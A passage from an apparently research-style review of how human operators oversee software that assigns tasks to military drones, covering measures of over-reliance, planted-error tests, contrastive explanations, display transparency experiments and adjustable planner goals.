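To fill in such a table, someone has to know which plans were right. This is difficult for allocations because a plan can be only slightly worse than the best one. In the three-drone example, it isn't obvious whether approving the 18-point plan is misuse when a 20-point plan exists. Researchers have to choose a cut-off, and the rates of misuse and disuse depend on it.

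### Sensitivity and bias

Signal detection theory separates how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they give one of the two answers. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people who check AI outputs for errors. For plans, the hit rate (H) is the share of wrong plans that the operator rejects, and the false-alarm rate (F) is the share of right plans that the operator rejects. Sensitivity (d′) and bias (c) are then:

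d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. The selective operator rejects 60% of the wrong plans and 5% of the right ones, which gives a sensitivity of about 1.9. The random operator rejects 16% of both, so its sensitivity is zero. Both operators have a positive bias, 0.7 for the selective one and 1.0 for the random one, so both lean towards accepting plans.

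Bias can change while sensitivity stays the same. If the selective operator became more suspicious but no better at spotting flaws, c might fall to zero while d′ stayed at 1.9. The operator would then reject 83% of the wrong plans and 17% of the right ones, and the acceptance rate would drop from 84% to 70%. On average, the operator would accept 3.4 wrong plans instead of 8, but would reject 13.7 right plans instead of 4.

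Whether this is an improvement depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. If both kinds are equally harmful, suspicion makes things worse, because the total rises from 12 mistakes to about 17. If accepting a wrong plan is four times as harmful as rejecting a right one, the total harm falls from 36 to about 27, counting each rejected right plan as 1.

*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives a general formula for the best threshold. In terms of plans, it is:

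(right plans ÷ wrong plans) × (cost of rejecting a right plan ÷ cost of accepting a wrong one)

The harm from each mistake is how much worse the outcome is than if the operator had decided correctly. In this example, the threshold is 4 when both mistakes are equally harmful, so the operator should reject a plan only when the evidence is at least four times as likely to come from a wrong plan as from a right one. The threshold falls to 1 when accepting a wrong plan is four times as harmful as rejecting a right one. An operator who rejects many plans may therefore be responding sensibly to the greater harm of accepting a wrong one, and need not be any better at spotting flaws.

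### A choice between two vehicles

*Deciphering Automation Transparency* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025) tested how recommendations affect people's choices in a very small allocation problem. In 120 simulated missions, 142 students at the University of Western Australia chose which of two unmanned vehicles to send. The software recommended a vehicle in 60 of the missions and made no recommendation in the rest.

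The students had up to a minute to compare how quickly each vehicle would arrive, how easily others could discover it and how much fuel it would use. Each mission weighted these three quantities differently, such as 45%, 45% and 10%. Conditions such as traffic changed a vehicle's numbers only if they were along its path. The software sometimes missed or miscalculated one of these effects, and it recommended the right vehicle 82.5% of the time. The students knew it was highly reliable but not perfect.

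Students chose the right vehicle 89% of the time with recommendations and 85% without. Their correct decisions were also slightly faster with recommendations, at 16.1 seconds instead of 17.4. Someone who followed every recommendation would have been right only 82.5% of the time, so students and software together did better than either alone. They could still have improved, because if the students' and the software's mistakes were independent, at least one of them would have been right in about 97% of missions.

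An acceptance rate would be a poor measure of this performance. Students could reach 89% accuracy with an acceptance rate of about 72%, if they rejected every wrong recommendation and 13% of the right ones, or about 94%, if they accepted every right recommendation and 63% of the wrong ones.

The recommendations may have made students check the display less carefully. Two of the three groups, 96 students in all, saw graphs of how the software had scored the vehicles. After each choice, they had three seconds to say whether this information was accurate. They were right 94% of the time without recommendations and 93% with them. Gegoff and colleagues take this as a sign that people process information more deeply when the software doesn't suggest an answer.

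The difference was statistically significant but tiny, at less than one mission in 60. The students also learned after every mission whether they had been right, which drone operators often can't find out. A recommendation might weaken people's checks much more when the plan covers ten drones and they get no feedback, but this experiment can't show whether it does.

Recommendations can also change which mistakes people make. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 people to judge whether a theme was present in a set of 16 words. Participants who received AI recommendations, which were right 70% of the time, needed less evidence to say that a theme was present, but their accuracy and sensitivity did not differ significantly from those of the other participants. Participants who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity, but their knowledge had no effect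 on this shift. Judging word sets is very different from reviewing drone plans, but the result suggests that even measuring operators' accuracy could fail to detect a change in the kind of mistakes they make.

### Planting faulty plans

The most direct way to measure misuse is to plant faulty plans among an operator's real ones. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes such tests for AI systems generally. With armed drones, something would have to stop a faulty plan after the operator approved it, so testing would best begin in a simulator.

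Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, ran a similar test with engineering students who supervised a simulated life-support system. When something broke, software diagnosed the fault, and the students could open readings to check the diagnosis before ordering a repair. For 42 students, the software's first 18 diagnoses were correct and the 19th was wrong. Eighteen of these students accepted the wrong diagnosis. Of the 14 students who worked without the software, 13 identified the same fault correctly, so it wasn't especially hard to find. Accepting all 19 diagnoses would give a student an acceptance rate of 100%, and rejecting only the wrong one would give 95%.

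Without planted errors, collecting enough evidence can take a long time. If 3% of plans are faulty, a reviewer must check almost 700 to see 20 faulty ones. Even then the estimate is rough, because an operator who catches 12 of the 20 could plausibly have a true hit rate between 40% and 80%. An operator who sees only a few faulty plans may catch them all, in which case the formula for d′ gives infinity. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* describes a standard correction that turns five catches out of five into a hit rate of 5.5 out of 6, or 92%.

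Planting many faulty plans creates another difficulty, because people who find a flaw in every fifth plan have good reason to be more suspicious than those who find one in every thirtieth. Even one error can change how people behave. In a second experiment by Manzey and colleagues, half of 88 students encountered a wrong diagnosis early on. Only 2 of these 44 accepted another wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with 9 of the 44 who hadn't seen one before. Their trust fell after the early error and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, but they kept checking more thoroughly throughout the session.

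This is useful for training operators, but results from a repeated drill apply only to operators who have been through drills. It is also unclear whether the students became more likely to reject correct diagnoses, because Manzey and colleagues counted only the wrong diagnoses that the students accepted.

People who are suspicious of AI can still judge its output accurately. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checked figures that an AI had extracted from companies' emissions reports. Participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, while financial incentives had no consistent effect. According to the abstract, the experiment had 2,784 participants, so this is fairly strong evidence for that task.

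Planted errors can also show whether people defer to software in particular. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave education experts student work with a deliberately wrong score and told them that either a person or an AI had assigned the score. According to Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, the more than 1,300 teachers in the experiment were significantly less likely to correct an unfairly harsh score if they thought it came from an AI. A similar test could present the same flawed allocation as the work of either planning software or a staff officer.

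The test should include flaws that are hard to spot as well as obvious ones, but testers can plant only the kinds of flaw they have thought of. If nobody in the organisation has realised that the planner ignores cloud when it assigns infrared weapons, the test won't include that flaw.

### Comparing approval with the operator's own choice

Researchers can also ask people to decide before seeing the software's answer. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts it as over-reliance when someone starts with the right answer and switches to the AI's wrong one. If the person's first answer matches the advice, nobody can tell whether the advice had any influence.

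This takes too long for whole allocations during a mission, because people need minutes to plan one by hand. Asking about a single pairing would be quicker, such as which drone should do task 1 in the three-drone example. Many people would choose A, which has the highest value for that task. Someone who then approved the plan that sends B would be right to change their mind, so the measure has to include whether the plan was right as well as whether the person switched. People who have committed to an answer may also defend it and reject plans they would otherwise accept.

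Comparing people with and without the software's help avoids this problem. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) made this comparison on 122 questions where human judgement was most needed, 76 of which the AI had answered incorrectly. One form of assistance made people much more accurate when the AI was right, but not meaningfully more accurate when it was wrong. This method measures the effect on a group, so it can't identify which operators accept bad advice.

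### Clicks, seconds and edits

System logs can provide evidence from every mission without interrupting the operator. They could record which information the operator opened before approving a plan. An operator who never looked at the drones' payloads, and didn't already know them, can't have compared warheads before approving the plan.

People can open information without taking it in. Of the 18 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis in the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, 11 had opened every reading they needed to detect the mistake. In the second experiment, five students did the same, and four of them couldn't correctly report what they had seen. Operators who know the system counts their clicks can also open every panel just to raise the count. A quick question after approval, such as "What is drone B carrying?", would therefore be more informative than a list of clicks.

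Approval times have a similar weakness. Nobody can review a plan for ten drones in half a second, but a longer time doesn't prove that a review took place. In Benk and Miller's study, people given a recommendation took 28.9 seconds on average and people who explored the evidence without one took 48.5 seconds, but their accuracy did not differ significantly. A mandatory waiting period could delay approval without making inattentive operators review the plan.

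Looking at when operators slow down may be more useful. While the software's diagnoses were correct, the students who later caught the wrong one spent about as long on each reading as those who missed it. When the wrong diagnosis appeared, the students who caught it slowed down, while the others kept their usual pace. Reviewers could find this pattern in a log only if they knew which plans were faulty, so this method works best together with planted errors.

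Edits can make a plan worse, even though they seem to be clear evidence of human involvement. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* argues that people often override good advice because they feel a need to contribute. If commanders treat edits as proof of attention, operators also have a reason to make edits for show, such as swapping two identical drones, which wouldn't improve the plan.

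A better measure is whether the edited plan turns out better than the original. Researchers can run both plans many times in a simulator, but after a real mission nobody knows how the rejected plan would have gone. Researchers also shouldn't compare the plans using the planner's own score, because an edit that protects something the score ignores will look like a mistake.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares checklists with tests of whether overseers catch errors. A checklist might cover whether the system has a stop button and whether the overseer has had training, but a system could pass it even if its overseers never caught an error. The tests are expensive and require specialists, and their results may not apply in other settings. It is also unclear how often to repeat them after software updates or changes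 in personnel. A planner that is updated every month could have new flaws before the results of the last test are ready.

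## Do explanations help operators judge an allocation?

An explanation is useful to reviewers if it leads them to accept fewer wrong plans or reject fewer right ones. Allocations are hard to explain because a drone's task often depends on what the other drones would lose if it had a different one. In the three-drone example, the best plan sends A to task 2 because B would lose more than A by giving up task 1, not because of A's own speed or camera.

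### Answering "why not this drone?"

Someone who finds this plan odd will probably ask why A isn't doing task 1. Researchers call the answer a contrastive explanation, because it compares the plan with the alternative the questioner has in mind. To produce one, the software makes the assignment the person asked about, finds the best allocation for the remaining drones and tasks, and compares the two plans' totals. With A on task 1, B and C are worth 8 points on the other two tasks, whichever way they divide them. The answer could be: "A would score 2 more points on task 1, but B would have to move to task 2 and would score 4 fewer, so the total would fall from 20 to 18."

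This is easier to understand than an optimality certificate, but it proves less. It answers only one question, and the reviewer has to trust that the software found the best assignment for the remaining drones in the alternative plan. Suppose the reviewer asks why A isn't doing task 3. The best plan with that pairing sends B to task 1 and C to task 2, for a total of 16. If the software instead sent B to task 2 and C to task 1, it would report 14, which makes the alternative look worse than it is.

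The amount of detail also matters. A reviewer can't check an answer that says only "18 instead of 20". If the answer also includes B's value of 9 on task 1, the reviewer can see which number the plan depends on, and can dispute that value if they know that rain has obscured B's camera.

*CE-MRS* (Schneider, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents a system that lets a user ask why one or more robots in a team of different kinds of robots don't have certain tasks. The software creates an alternative allocation in which they do, then recalculates the schedule and routes, which depend on the allocation. If the alternative is impossible, the software gives the cause, such as a robot without the right equipment. Otherwise it lists how the alternative would change the length of the mission, the time for each task and the working time of each robot. It leaves out small differences to keep the answer readable.

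The information behind a plan can be wrong. If someone enters the wrong speed for a robot, for example, the planner will optimize the plan for that speed. When a task would take much longer, the system's answers mention the robot's speed as a possible reason, which gives the user a chance to notice the error.

Schneider and colleagues tested a system that explains plans by answering users' questions. In their study, 22 people each reviewed six plans for a search-and-rescue mission. The explanations significantly improved people's ability to find and fix errors, which in turn improved the robot teams' performance. This is the most relevant evidence for drone allocation, because participants reviewed whole plans and had to find the errors in them. However, the study was small, and the system answers only what users ask, so it may not help an operator who sees nothing odd in a faulty plan.

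### When the alternative is better

An explanation can't always justify the choices of a planner that only approximates the best plan. In the three-drone example, an operator might ask why A and B don't swap tasks in the bundle algorithm's 18-point plan. They should swap, because that would raise the total to 20.

Rachmut, Vasileiou and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems*, worked out when this can happen in distributed planning. They call an explanation valid if it shows that the alternative is no better than the plan. If changing any one assignment can't improve a plan, every question about a single assignment has a valid explanation. The same holds for questions about two assignments if changing two or fewer can't improve the plan, and so on. The 18-point plan meets only the one-assignment condition. Moving one drone alone would put two drones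 on the same task, but swapping two drones improves the plan.

The test used simulated meeting schedules that no single change could improve. Every question about a single meeting had a valid explanation. Questions that proposed the best alternative for three to nine meetings had one in only 78% to 86% of cases. In the other cases, the alternative was better than the plan. Every question that proposed a random alternative had a valid explanation, so a casual question is unlikely to expose a weak plan. When there is no valid explanation, the software should notify the operator that the alternative is better.

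In this method, the agent that receives the question collects the relevant costs from the other agents involved. It can then list the alternative's costs from largest to smallest and stop once they add up to at least the cost of the plan. If none of the remaining costs is negative, they can't make the alternative better, so the conclusion holds even if the software got them wrong. The method assumes that no messages get lost, which can't be guaranteed when a swarm is being jammed.

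Rachmut and colleagues also asked people to compare explanations of different lengths. In one group, 64% found an explanation based on two people's preferences easier to understand than one based on three. In the other group, 81% found an explanation based on two people's preferences easier than one based on four. Participants didn't have to judge whether the schedule was any good, so the result doesn't show whether short explanations help people find mistakes.

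### Convincing people and informing them

*Why didn't you allocate this task to them?* (Zahedi, Sengupta and Kambhampati, 2020) describes software that divides tasks among human teammates and generates contrastive explanations from a simulated negotiation. Each teammate knows how much effort a task would take them but can only guess how much it would take the others. In the simulation, the teammates take turns proposing an allocation, which the others accept or reject. The software works backwards from the end of the negotiation to find an allocation that everyone would accept.

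A teammate who thinks this allocation is unfair can propose another. The software then runs a negotiation from that proposal, using everyone's true costs. It shows the teammate, step by step, who would reject what, until the negotiation ends in an allocation that is no better for that teammate. In simulations, people who underestimated their teammates' costs needed longer explanations. An operator who knows drone A well but has little idea what B would lose is in a similar position.

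Zahedi and colleagues tested the software with 38 students, who imagined dividing up the work in a restaurant kitchen and on a class project. Most thought the proposed allocation was fair. Those who objected rated three explanations from 1 to 5: the negotiation, a full list of costs, and a bare statement that others wouldn't accept the alternative. For the class project, they found the negotiation the most convincing (4.4, compared with 3.4 for the list and 2.8 for the bare statement) but the hardest to understand (3.8, compared with 4.2 and 4.4). In the simpler kitchen scenario, they found the negotiation and the list equally convincing. Another 40 students saw only the negotiation, this time about dividing the work on a research paper, and judged it understandable and moderately convincing.

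These ratings are weak evidence that such explanations would help an operator. Few people rated the explanations in the first study, because most had no objection. The software also knew everyone's true costs, so participants never had to recognise an allocation based on wrong information. An explanation that persuades people to drop their objections could do harm if those objections are correct.

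*Contrastive Explanations of Centralized Multi-agent Optimization Solutions* (2023) has the same problem. It reports that, across four problem domains, people were more satisfied with contrastive explanations than with a baseline explanation. The study also measured how much people wanted to complain about the solution, but less desire to complain is an improvement only if the solution is right.

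### Plans that are easier to read

Another approach is to choose allocations that people can understand without an explanation. Habibian and Losey (2022), in *Encouraging Human Interaction with Robot Teams*, call an allocation legible if an observer can tell from the robots' movements which robot is doing what. Their software chooses the allocation and the movements together to make the allocation as legible as possible, even if the work takes longer.

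In an online experiment, 50 people watched clips of simulated teams and guessed each member's task. They guessed more accurately when the team was legible than when it was merely efficient. In one of the two simulations, they preferred to join the legible team in 111 of 150 comparisons. Another 50 people compared legible teams with teams that also divided the work fairly. They chose the fair team 77% of the time when fairness meant an equal number of tasks, but only 47% when it meant equal travel distances.

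Habibian and Losey then had 11 people work with two robot arms to clear tennis balls from a table. People recognised their own task more accurately, but no sooner, with legible allocations than with efficient ones. The researchers had deliberately picked efficient allocations that were hard to read, so the difference is probably smaller for typical efficient allocations.

Legible movements could help a supervisor notice that the wrong drone is heading for a target. They wouldn't show whether another drone would have been a better choice. An enemy who can see the movements could also infer the swarm's plan from them.

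### Three levels of transparency

Contrastive explanations depend on someone asking a question. Most experiments with operators have instead varied transparency, meaning how much the display shows about the software's intentions, reasons and expectations. Many use a three-level model that Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed in 2014. A display at one level usually includes everything from the levels below. The right-hand column shows how each level might apply to the three-drone example.

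| Level | What the display adds | Possible display |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Intent | The goal and the proposed action | A to task 2, B to task 1, C to task 3, for the highest total |
| 2. Reasoning | Why the software proposes it | B would lose 4 points by moving to task 2, while A loses only 2 |
| 3. Projected outcome | What the software expects to happen, and how sure it is | B should reach task 1 in six minutes, but rain could spoil its pictures |

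*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) describes two experiments with opposite results. In a 2016 experiment by Mercado and colleagues, higher levels of transparency led people to use advice about unmanned vehicles more accurately, without slowing them down or adding to their workload. In an experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues, people with the fuller display agreed with the software more often, rejected less of its wrong advice and were worse at telling right advice from wrong.

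### Reasons that helped, and a detail that didn't

Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, studied complacency, which in their experiments meant accepting wrong advice. Participants supervised a convoy of a crewed vehicle, an unmanned ground vehicle and a drone. As the convoy approached possible danger, software recommended a different route. Over three missions, it made 18 recommendations, six of them wrong. Participants also had to watch for threats on camera and read messages from a commander, some of which showed that a recommendation was wrong.

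In the first experiment, 20 people saw only the recommendation, 20 also saw the reason for it, and 20 saw the reason and how many hours old the information was. Those who saw only the recommendation accepted an average of 3.25 of the six wrong recommendations. Those who saw only the recommendation and the reason accepted an average of 1.14, presumably because they could compare the reason with the commander's latest message. Those who also saw the age of the information accepted an average of 2.65.

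Wright and colleagues attribute this increase to ambiguity. A participant who learns that a report is four hours old still has to work out whether its age matters, and may find it easier to leave that judgment to the software. So adding a true and relevant detail can make a display worse if people don't know what to do with the detail.

Participants who saw only the reasons accepted the fewest wrong recommendations but gave the software the lowest trust ratings. Trust ratings were highest for the display with the ages, so designers who relied on them would have chosen that display.

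When participants in a second experiment also received information about the alternative route, reasons had little effect on complacency, and performance depended more on individual differences. Reasons may be most useful when they give the operator new information.

### More right advice accepted, but as much wrong advice

Tatasciore and colleagues used the vehicle-choice task described earlier, in which software recommends one of two unmanned vehicles. They gave 131 students 200 missions each, half with a sparse display and half with a fuller one. The sparse display showed how much weight the software gave to speed, discoverability and fuel. The fuller display also showed which vehicle the software rated better on each factor and how it had adjusted the scores for conditions such as rain. The advice was right 75% of the time.

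With the fuller display, students accepted 91% of the right advice, compared with 86% with the sparse display, and made correct decisions roughly one second faster. They also reported a lower workload and more trust. But they accepted 27% of the wrong advice, about the same as the 28% with the sparse display. Over 100 missions, students using the fuller display would accept about four more right recommendations than with the sparse one, and would still accept about seven wrong ones.

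Both the students' sensitivity (their ability to tell right advice from wrong) and their bias towards agreeing with the software increased. If the bias had stayed the same, the gain in sensitivity would have raised the share of wrong advice they rejected from 72% to roughly 77%. Instead, nearly all of the gain came from accepting more of the right advice. Similarly, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) found in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* that transparency stopped people from rejecting too much advice from unreliable software, but not from accepting too much from reliable software.

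One reason may be that errors were easy to overlook even on the fuller display. When the software did not account for rain, the rain symbol was missing from its graph. Students could catch this only by comparing the graph with the map, and they had at most 25 seconds for the whole decision. Wright's participants needed to compare only one stated reason with the messages they had received.

The table shows how differently the displays affected wrong advice in the two experiments.

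| Experiment | Display | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wright and colleagues, 60 people | Recommendation only | 93% | 54% |
| | With reasons | 91% | 19% |
| | With reasons and age of information | 94% | 44% |
| Tatasciore and colleagues, 131 people | Sparse | 86% | 28% |
| | Fuller | 91% | 27% |

### Does it help if the software admits doubt?

About half of the students in the 2024 experiment also saw the software's confidence rating for each recommendation. They had learned that "highly confident" advice was right 90% of the time and "somewhat confident" advice 60% of the time, and both figures were accurate.

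This information did not improve their decisions overall. The confidence label changed how willing they were to agree with the software, but not how well they could tell right advice from wrong. When the software was somewhat confident, they rejected 74% of the wrong advice, compared with 64% when it was highly confident, but they also accepted less of the right advice, 87% compared with 91%.

A confidence label doesn't show where an error might be. Even "somewhat confident" advice is right more often than not, so the label gives operators a reason to check more carefully but doesn't help them do it. A high-confidence label can also give false reassurance, and students accepted more than a third of the wrong advice that came with one. For an allocation, "B's value on task 1 is uncertain because of rain" would probably be more useful than "70% confident", because an operator could look up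 the weather.

### Letting operators open the explanation themselves

People might pay more attention to an explanation if they have chosen to see it. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, in two experiments with 73 and 88 students. The students used the sparse display for some missions and the fuller one for others, and in a third set they could choose between the two. The advice was right 80% of the time.

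When they could choose the display, students used the fuller one on 39% of missions in the first experiment and 43% in the second, or 41% overall. Across both experiments, 33 of the 161 students never chose it and 16 always did. Having the choice did not make them use the advice more accurately than either fixed display did.

In the first experiment, students chose the fuller display more often for missions they considered difficult, but not significantly more often for those with higher stakes. The stakes were only part of a bonus of up to 30 Australian dollars, so people might behave differently when lives are at risk. Still, an operator can underestimate how hard a plan is to check. If a plan looks simple because the planner has missed something, the operator is less likely to open the explanation, even though that is when it is most needed.

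Tatasciore and colleagues reported a somewhat more encouraging result from an earlier experiment. Participants who could ask for more information did so on 68% of trials. They decided faster than people who had to step through all of it, with similar accuracy. Letting people choose may therefore save time, even if it doesn't help them catch more errors.

### What the pooled results show

In the 2025 experiments, even the fixed fuller display did not significantly improve sensitivity. This conflicted with earlier results from Tatasciore and colleagues, so they pooled these two experiments with four earlier ones that used the same or a very similar task. On average, the fuller display improved sensitivity, sped up correct decisions, lowered workload and raised trust. It also made people more inclined to agree with the software and did not make them significantly better at rejecting wrong advice.

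The pooled analysis is better evidence than any one of the six experiments, but it covers only one research group's work on one task. The four earlier experiments all found better sensitivity with the fuller display, so the pool can't include the experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues, which found worse sensitivity. Adding that experiment and other groups' work to the pool might show a smaller benefit.

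The case for transparency also depends on which mistakes matter most. The pooled results are a strong argument for fuller displays if the main problem is operators wasting time by rejecting good plans, but they offer little support if review is meant to stop the rare plan that would send a heavy warhead into a crowded street. The convoy experiment shows that giving reasons can help people reject wrong advice, but adding one extra detail can undo much of the benefit.

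### From two options to a whole plan

Most of these tests offered people two options, so rejecting the wrong one left only the right one. But an operator who rejects a plan for ten drones still has millions of others to choose from. The closest evidence comes from an earlier experiment that Gegoff and colleagues summarise, in which transparency improved people's use of advice in a simulated swarm task.

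A display for a larger plan also has to show far more information. The fuller display in the vehicle-choice task had six bars, showing three quantities for each of two vehicles. A similar display for every possible pairing of ten drones with ten tasks would need 300 bars, and it still wouldn't directly show what the other drones would lose if one drone changed tasks.

Contrastive explanations avoid this by showing only the part of the plan that someone has asked about. To help operators who don't know what to ask, the software could list every drone that the plan doesn't assign to its own highest-value task and show how far the total would fall if that drone were sent there. In the three-drone example, it would list A and C, and in both cases the total would fall to 18. But if forty drones all had their highest value on the same few tasks, the list would include nearly all of them.

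## Should operators reassign tasks by hand or change the planner's goals?

An operator who disagrees with a plan can reassign a drone by hand or change the weights in the planner's objective function. The effect of a hand edit is obvious for the reassigned drone but less so for the others. A weight change may have no effect, while a slightly larger one can rearrange much of the plan.

### Both methods on three drones

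In the three-drone example, fixing A to task 1 lowers the best total from 20 to 18 and moves B to another task. Two plans tie at 18, so the planner chooses how B and C divide the other two tasks. The operator sees A go where they wanted, but may not notice that B has left its best task or that the total has dropped.

Suppose instead that task 3 has become more important. The operator could multiply the values in its column by a weight:

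| Weight on task 3 | Best plan | Total with this weight | Total with the original values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A2, B1, C3 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | A2, B1, C3 | 23 | 20 |
| 3 | Three plans tie | 26 | 20 or 18 |
| 4 | A1, B3, C2 or A2, B3, C1 | 30 | 18 |

Doubling the weight on task 3 doesn't change the assignment. C already does task 3, and sending B instead would gain one point there, multiplied by the weight, but lose three points on the other tasks, so the switch raises the total score only if the weight is above 3. An operator who doubles the weight and sees no change may think the control is broken. If they double it again, B moves to task 3, and either C alone or both other drones change tasks too.

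The new total of 30 can't be compared directly with the old total of 20 because the two use different weights. The old plan would score 29 with the new weight, and both new plans score 18 with the original values. A display should therefore score the old and new plans with the same weights.

The operator could have reached the same two plans by fixing B to task 3, but the two methods would give different results if B dropped out. The instruction about B would no longer apply, and with the original values the planner would assign A and C to tasks 1 and 2 and leave task 3 undone. With the quadrupled weight, A would do task 1 and C would do task 3. The new weight also affects plans in situations the operator hasn't seen, which is useful if the priority is still right but harmful if the operator forgets to change the weight back.

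### Thirty people and three interfaces

Clare, Cummings and colleagues (2012) tested adjustable goals in the 30-person OPS-USERS simulator experiment described earlier, reported in *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*. The goals were to search as much area as possible, carry out the operator's own search tasks, track targets, destroy hostile ones and save fuel.

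Ten people used a planner with fixed goals. Another ten could select one of the five goals at a time, and the last ten could select any combination. A selected goal had a weight of 1, and an unselected one usually had 0.05. The researchers allowed only these two settings because people who adjust a number tend to stay too close to its starting value.

If an operator selected only area coverage, which took a single click, the vehicles stopped following the targets they had found and ignored the operator's own search tasks.

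Each operator completed two 20-minute missions. In one, the rules of engagement, which specify when operators may use force, required them throughout to track every target and destroy the hostile ones. In the other, new orders arrived every five minutes. Operators first had to search widely, then search two particular parts of the map, then track targets closely, and finally destroy all hostile targets. The orders prohibited destroying any target in the first ten minutes.

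| | Fixed goals | One goal at a time | Any combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets found, steady rules | 72% | 87% | 84% |
| Targets found, changing rules | 90% | 91% | 89% |
| Targets found in first five minutes, changing rules (out of 10) | 5.8 | 7.0 | 5.9 |
| Questions about the mission answered correctly, steady rules | 80% | 75% | 95% |
| Questions about the mission answered correctly, changing rules | 70% | 85% | 95% |
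| Changes of goal per mission | None possible | 28.3 | 12.4 |
| Operators who destroyed a target during the ban | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The groups did not differ significantly in overall mission performance, meaning the area searched and the targets found, tracked and destroyed. But with ten people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. Under steady rules, the fixed-goals group found 72% of targets, well below the other two groups.

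That gap disappeared when the rules changed, even though the fixed-goals group still couldn't adjust the planner. The orders in that mission began by telling people to search, which may have led them to create more search tasks. Telling operators what matters may therefore help as much as letting them change the planner's goals, although one mission may also have been easier than the other.

The fixed-goals planner also used a different formula from the other groups' planner. It used the simulator's original formula, which rewarded the number of tasks assigned and short travel times, while the other groups' planner used a new formula built on the five goals. Any difference between the groups could therefore come from the formula itself, whether or not people adjusted it.

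The single-goal interface worked best when the orders named a single goal. Its users found more targets in the first five minutes, when searching was the priority, but lost this lead by the end. The third set of orders ranked three goals: tracking, saving fuel and destroying targets. Neither interface could represent this ranking, because the single-goal interface accepted only one goal and the combination interface gave all three equal weight.

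People with the combination interface answered questions about the mission most accurately. They were also better than the fixed-goals group at relabelling unknown targets after receiving new intelligence. Choosing several goals may have encouraged them to keep track of what was happening.

This evidence is tentative. Clare's 2010 thesis on the same experiment, *Dynamic Human-Computer Collaboration in Real-time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, counts about 36 statistical tests, of which roughly two would probably give a false positive. The differences in awareness don't pass a stricter threshold that allows for this. The clearest benefit of adjustable goals was that the combination group rated their own performance higher. That difference does pass the stricter threshold, but their measured performance was no better.

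### A weight of zero and three forbidden strikes

When an operator deselected the goal of destroying targets, its weight fell to zero instead of the 0.05 used for other deselected goals, so that the planner would not plan strikes without permission.

A small weight on this goal would have given strikes lower priority than other work, but it would not have prohibited them. The planner scored the goal by the share of eligible hostile targets that the plan assigned for destruction. If there is one such target and the armed drone has nothing else to do, assigning the strike adds 0.05 to the score and leaving the drone idle adds nothing, so the planner would assign the strike.

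Giving strikes a weight of zero removes the reward for them but does not forbid them. A planner that plans further ahead might still assign a strike, because destroying a target frees the vehicle tracking it for other tasks. Removing strikes from the task list would prevent them more reliably.

Operators in the fixed-goals group could not switch strikes off, so their planner kept creating them during the ban. A window then opened where the operator could approve the strike or cancel it, and cancelling also relabelled the target as unknown. All ten operators in this group cancelled at least once during the mission with changing rules, and nine did so at least twice. The 20 operators with adjustable goals cancelled only one strike between them across all their missions.

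Many people in the fixed-goals group never restored the hostile label after the ban ended, so the researchers excluded that group when comparing how many targets people destroyed under changing rules. But nobody in the group broke the ban, so asking about each strike worked in this case, although it was a nuisance and corrupted the target list.

Only three operators destroyed a target during the ban, and all three used the single-goal interface. The armed drone pursued hostile targets only if the operator had selected that goal, and the operator also had to approve the launch. Each of the three must therefore have selected destruction as the goal at some point and then approved a launch that the orders prohibited.

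The interface may not be to blame, because three such operators would all fall into the same group of ten about 9% of the time even if it made no difference. Clare suggests inexperience, poor training, poor design and the large number of goal changes as possible causes. People with this interface changed the goal roughly every 40 seconds, which gave them many chances to make a mistake. A ban on using force shouldn't depend on a setting that people change so often.

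### Popular controls and lower scores

Clare and colleagues also summarise an experiment by Forest and colleagues, in which six people planned a mission for several drones before take-off. Some interfaces had sliders for weighting target value, risk, the share of missiles used, distance and mission time. The instructions encouraged participants to aim for high target value and a short mission.

Participants gave their highest rating to the interface with the most control over the weights, and they trusted its solutions more. But an interface that didn't let people change the weights produced the best plans when judged only by target value and mission time.

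People didn't necessarily make the plans worse. They told the researchers that they had applied their own tolerance for risk. A longer route that kept a drone away from enemy defences would lose points for time and gain none for safety. Whether that plan was better depends on how much delay a commander would accept to avoid losing a drone.

If operators choose for themselves how much weight the planner gives each goal, two people with the same orders could send drones into very different levels of danger, and their commander might not know. One solution would be for the commander to set a range for each weight and let operators adjust it only within that range.

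The participants had up to 15 minutes to plan, and each software search took 20 to 30 seconds, so they could try several settings and compare the results. That would be much harder with drones already in the air. With six participants, the experiment is also too small to show how common these preferences are.

Operators can combine the two methods. Clare describes a study by Bruni and Cummings in which people matched Tomahawk cruise missiles with missions. In one interface, they ranked criteria to change the weights, let the software draft a plan and then adjusted it by hand. Their results did not differ significantly from those of a more manual method, but they needed far fewer steps. Changing the weights first seems sensible, because the software can then handle most of the plan and the operator can save hand edits for the exceptions.

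In *Trust-based design of human-guided algorithms*, Thomer (2007) tested controls and displays meant to help people judge how far to trust software that routes military aircraft to targets. The design significantly affected trust and, in some cases, the quality of the final plans. Thomer still concluded that operators needed more information about how the software reached its solution.

### Asking "what if"

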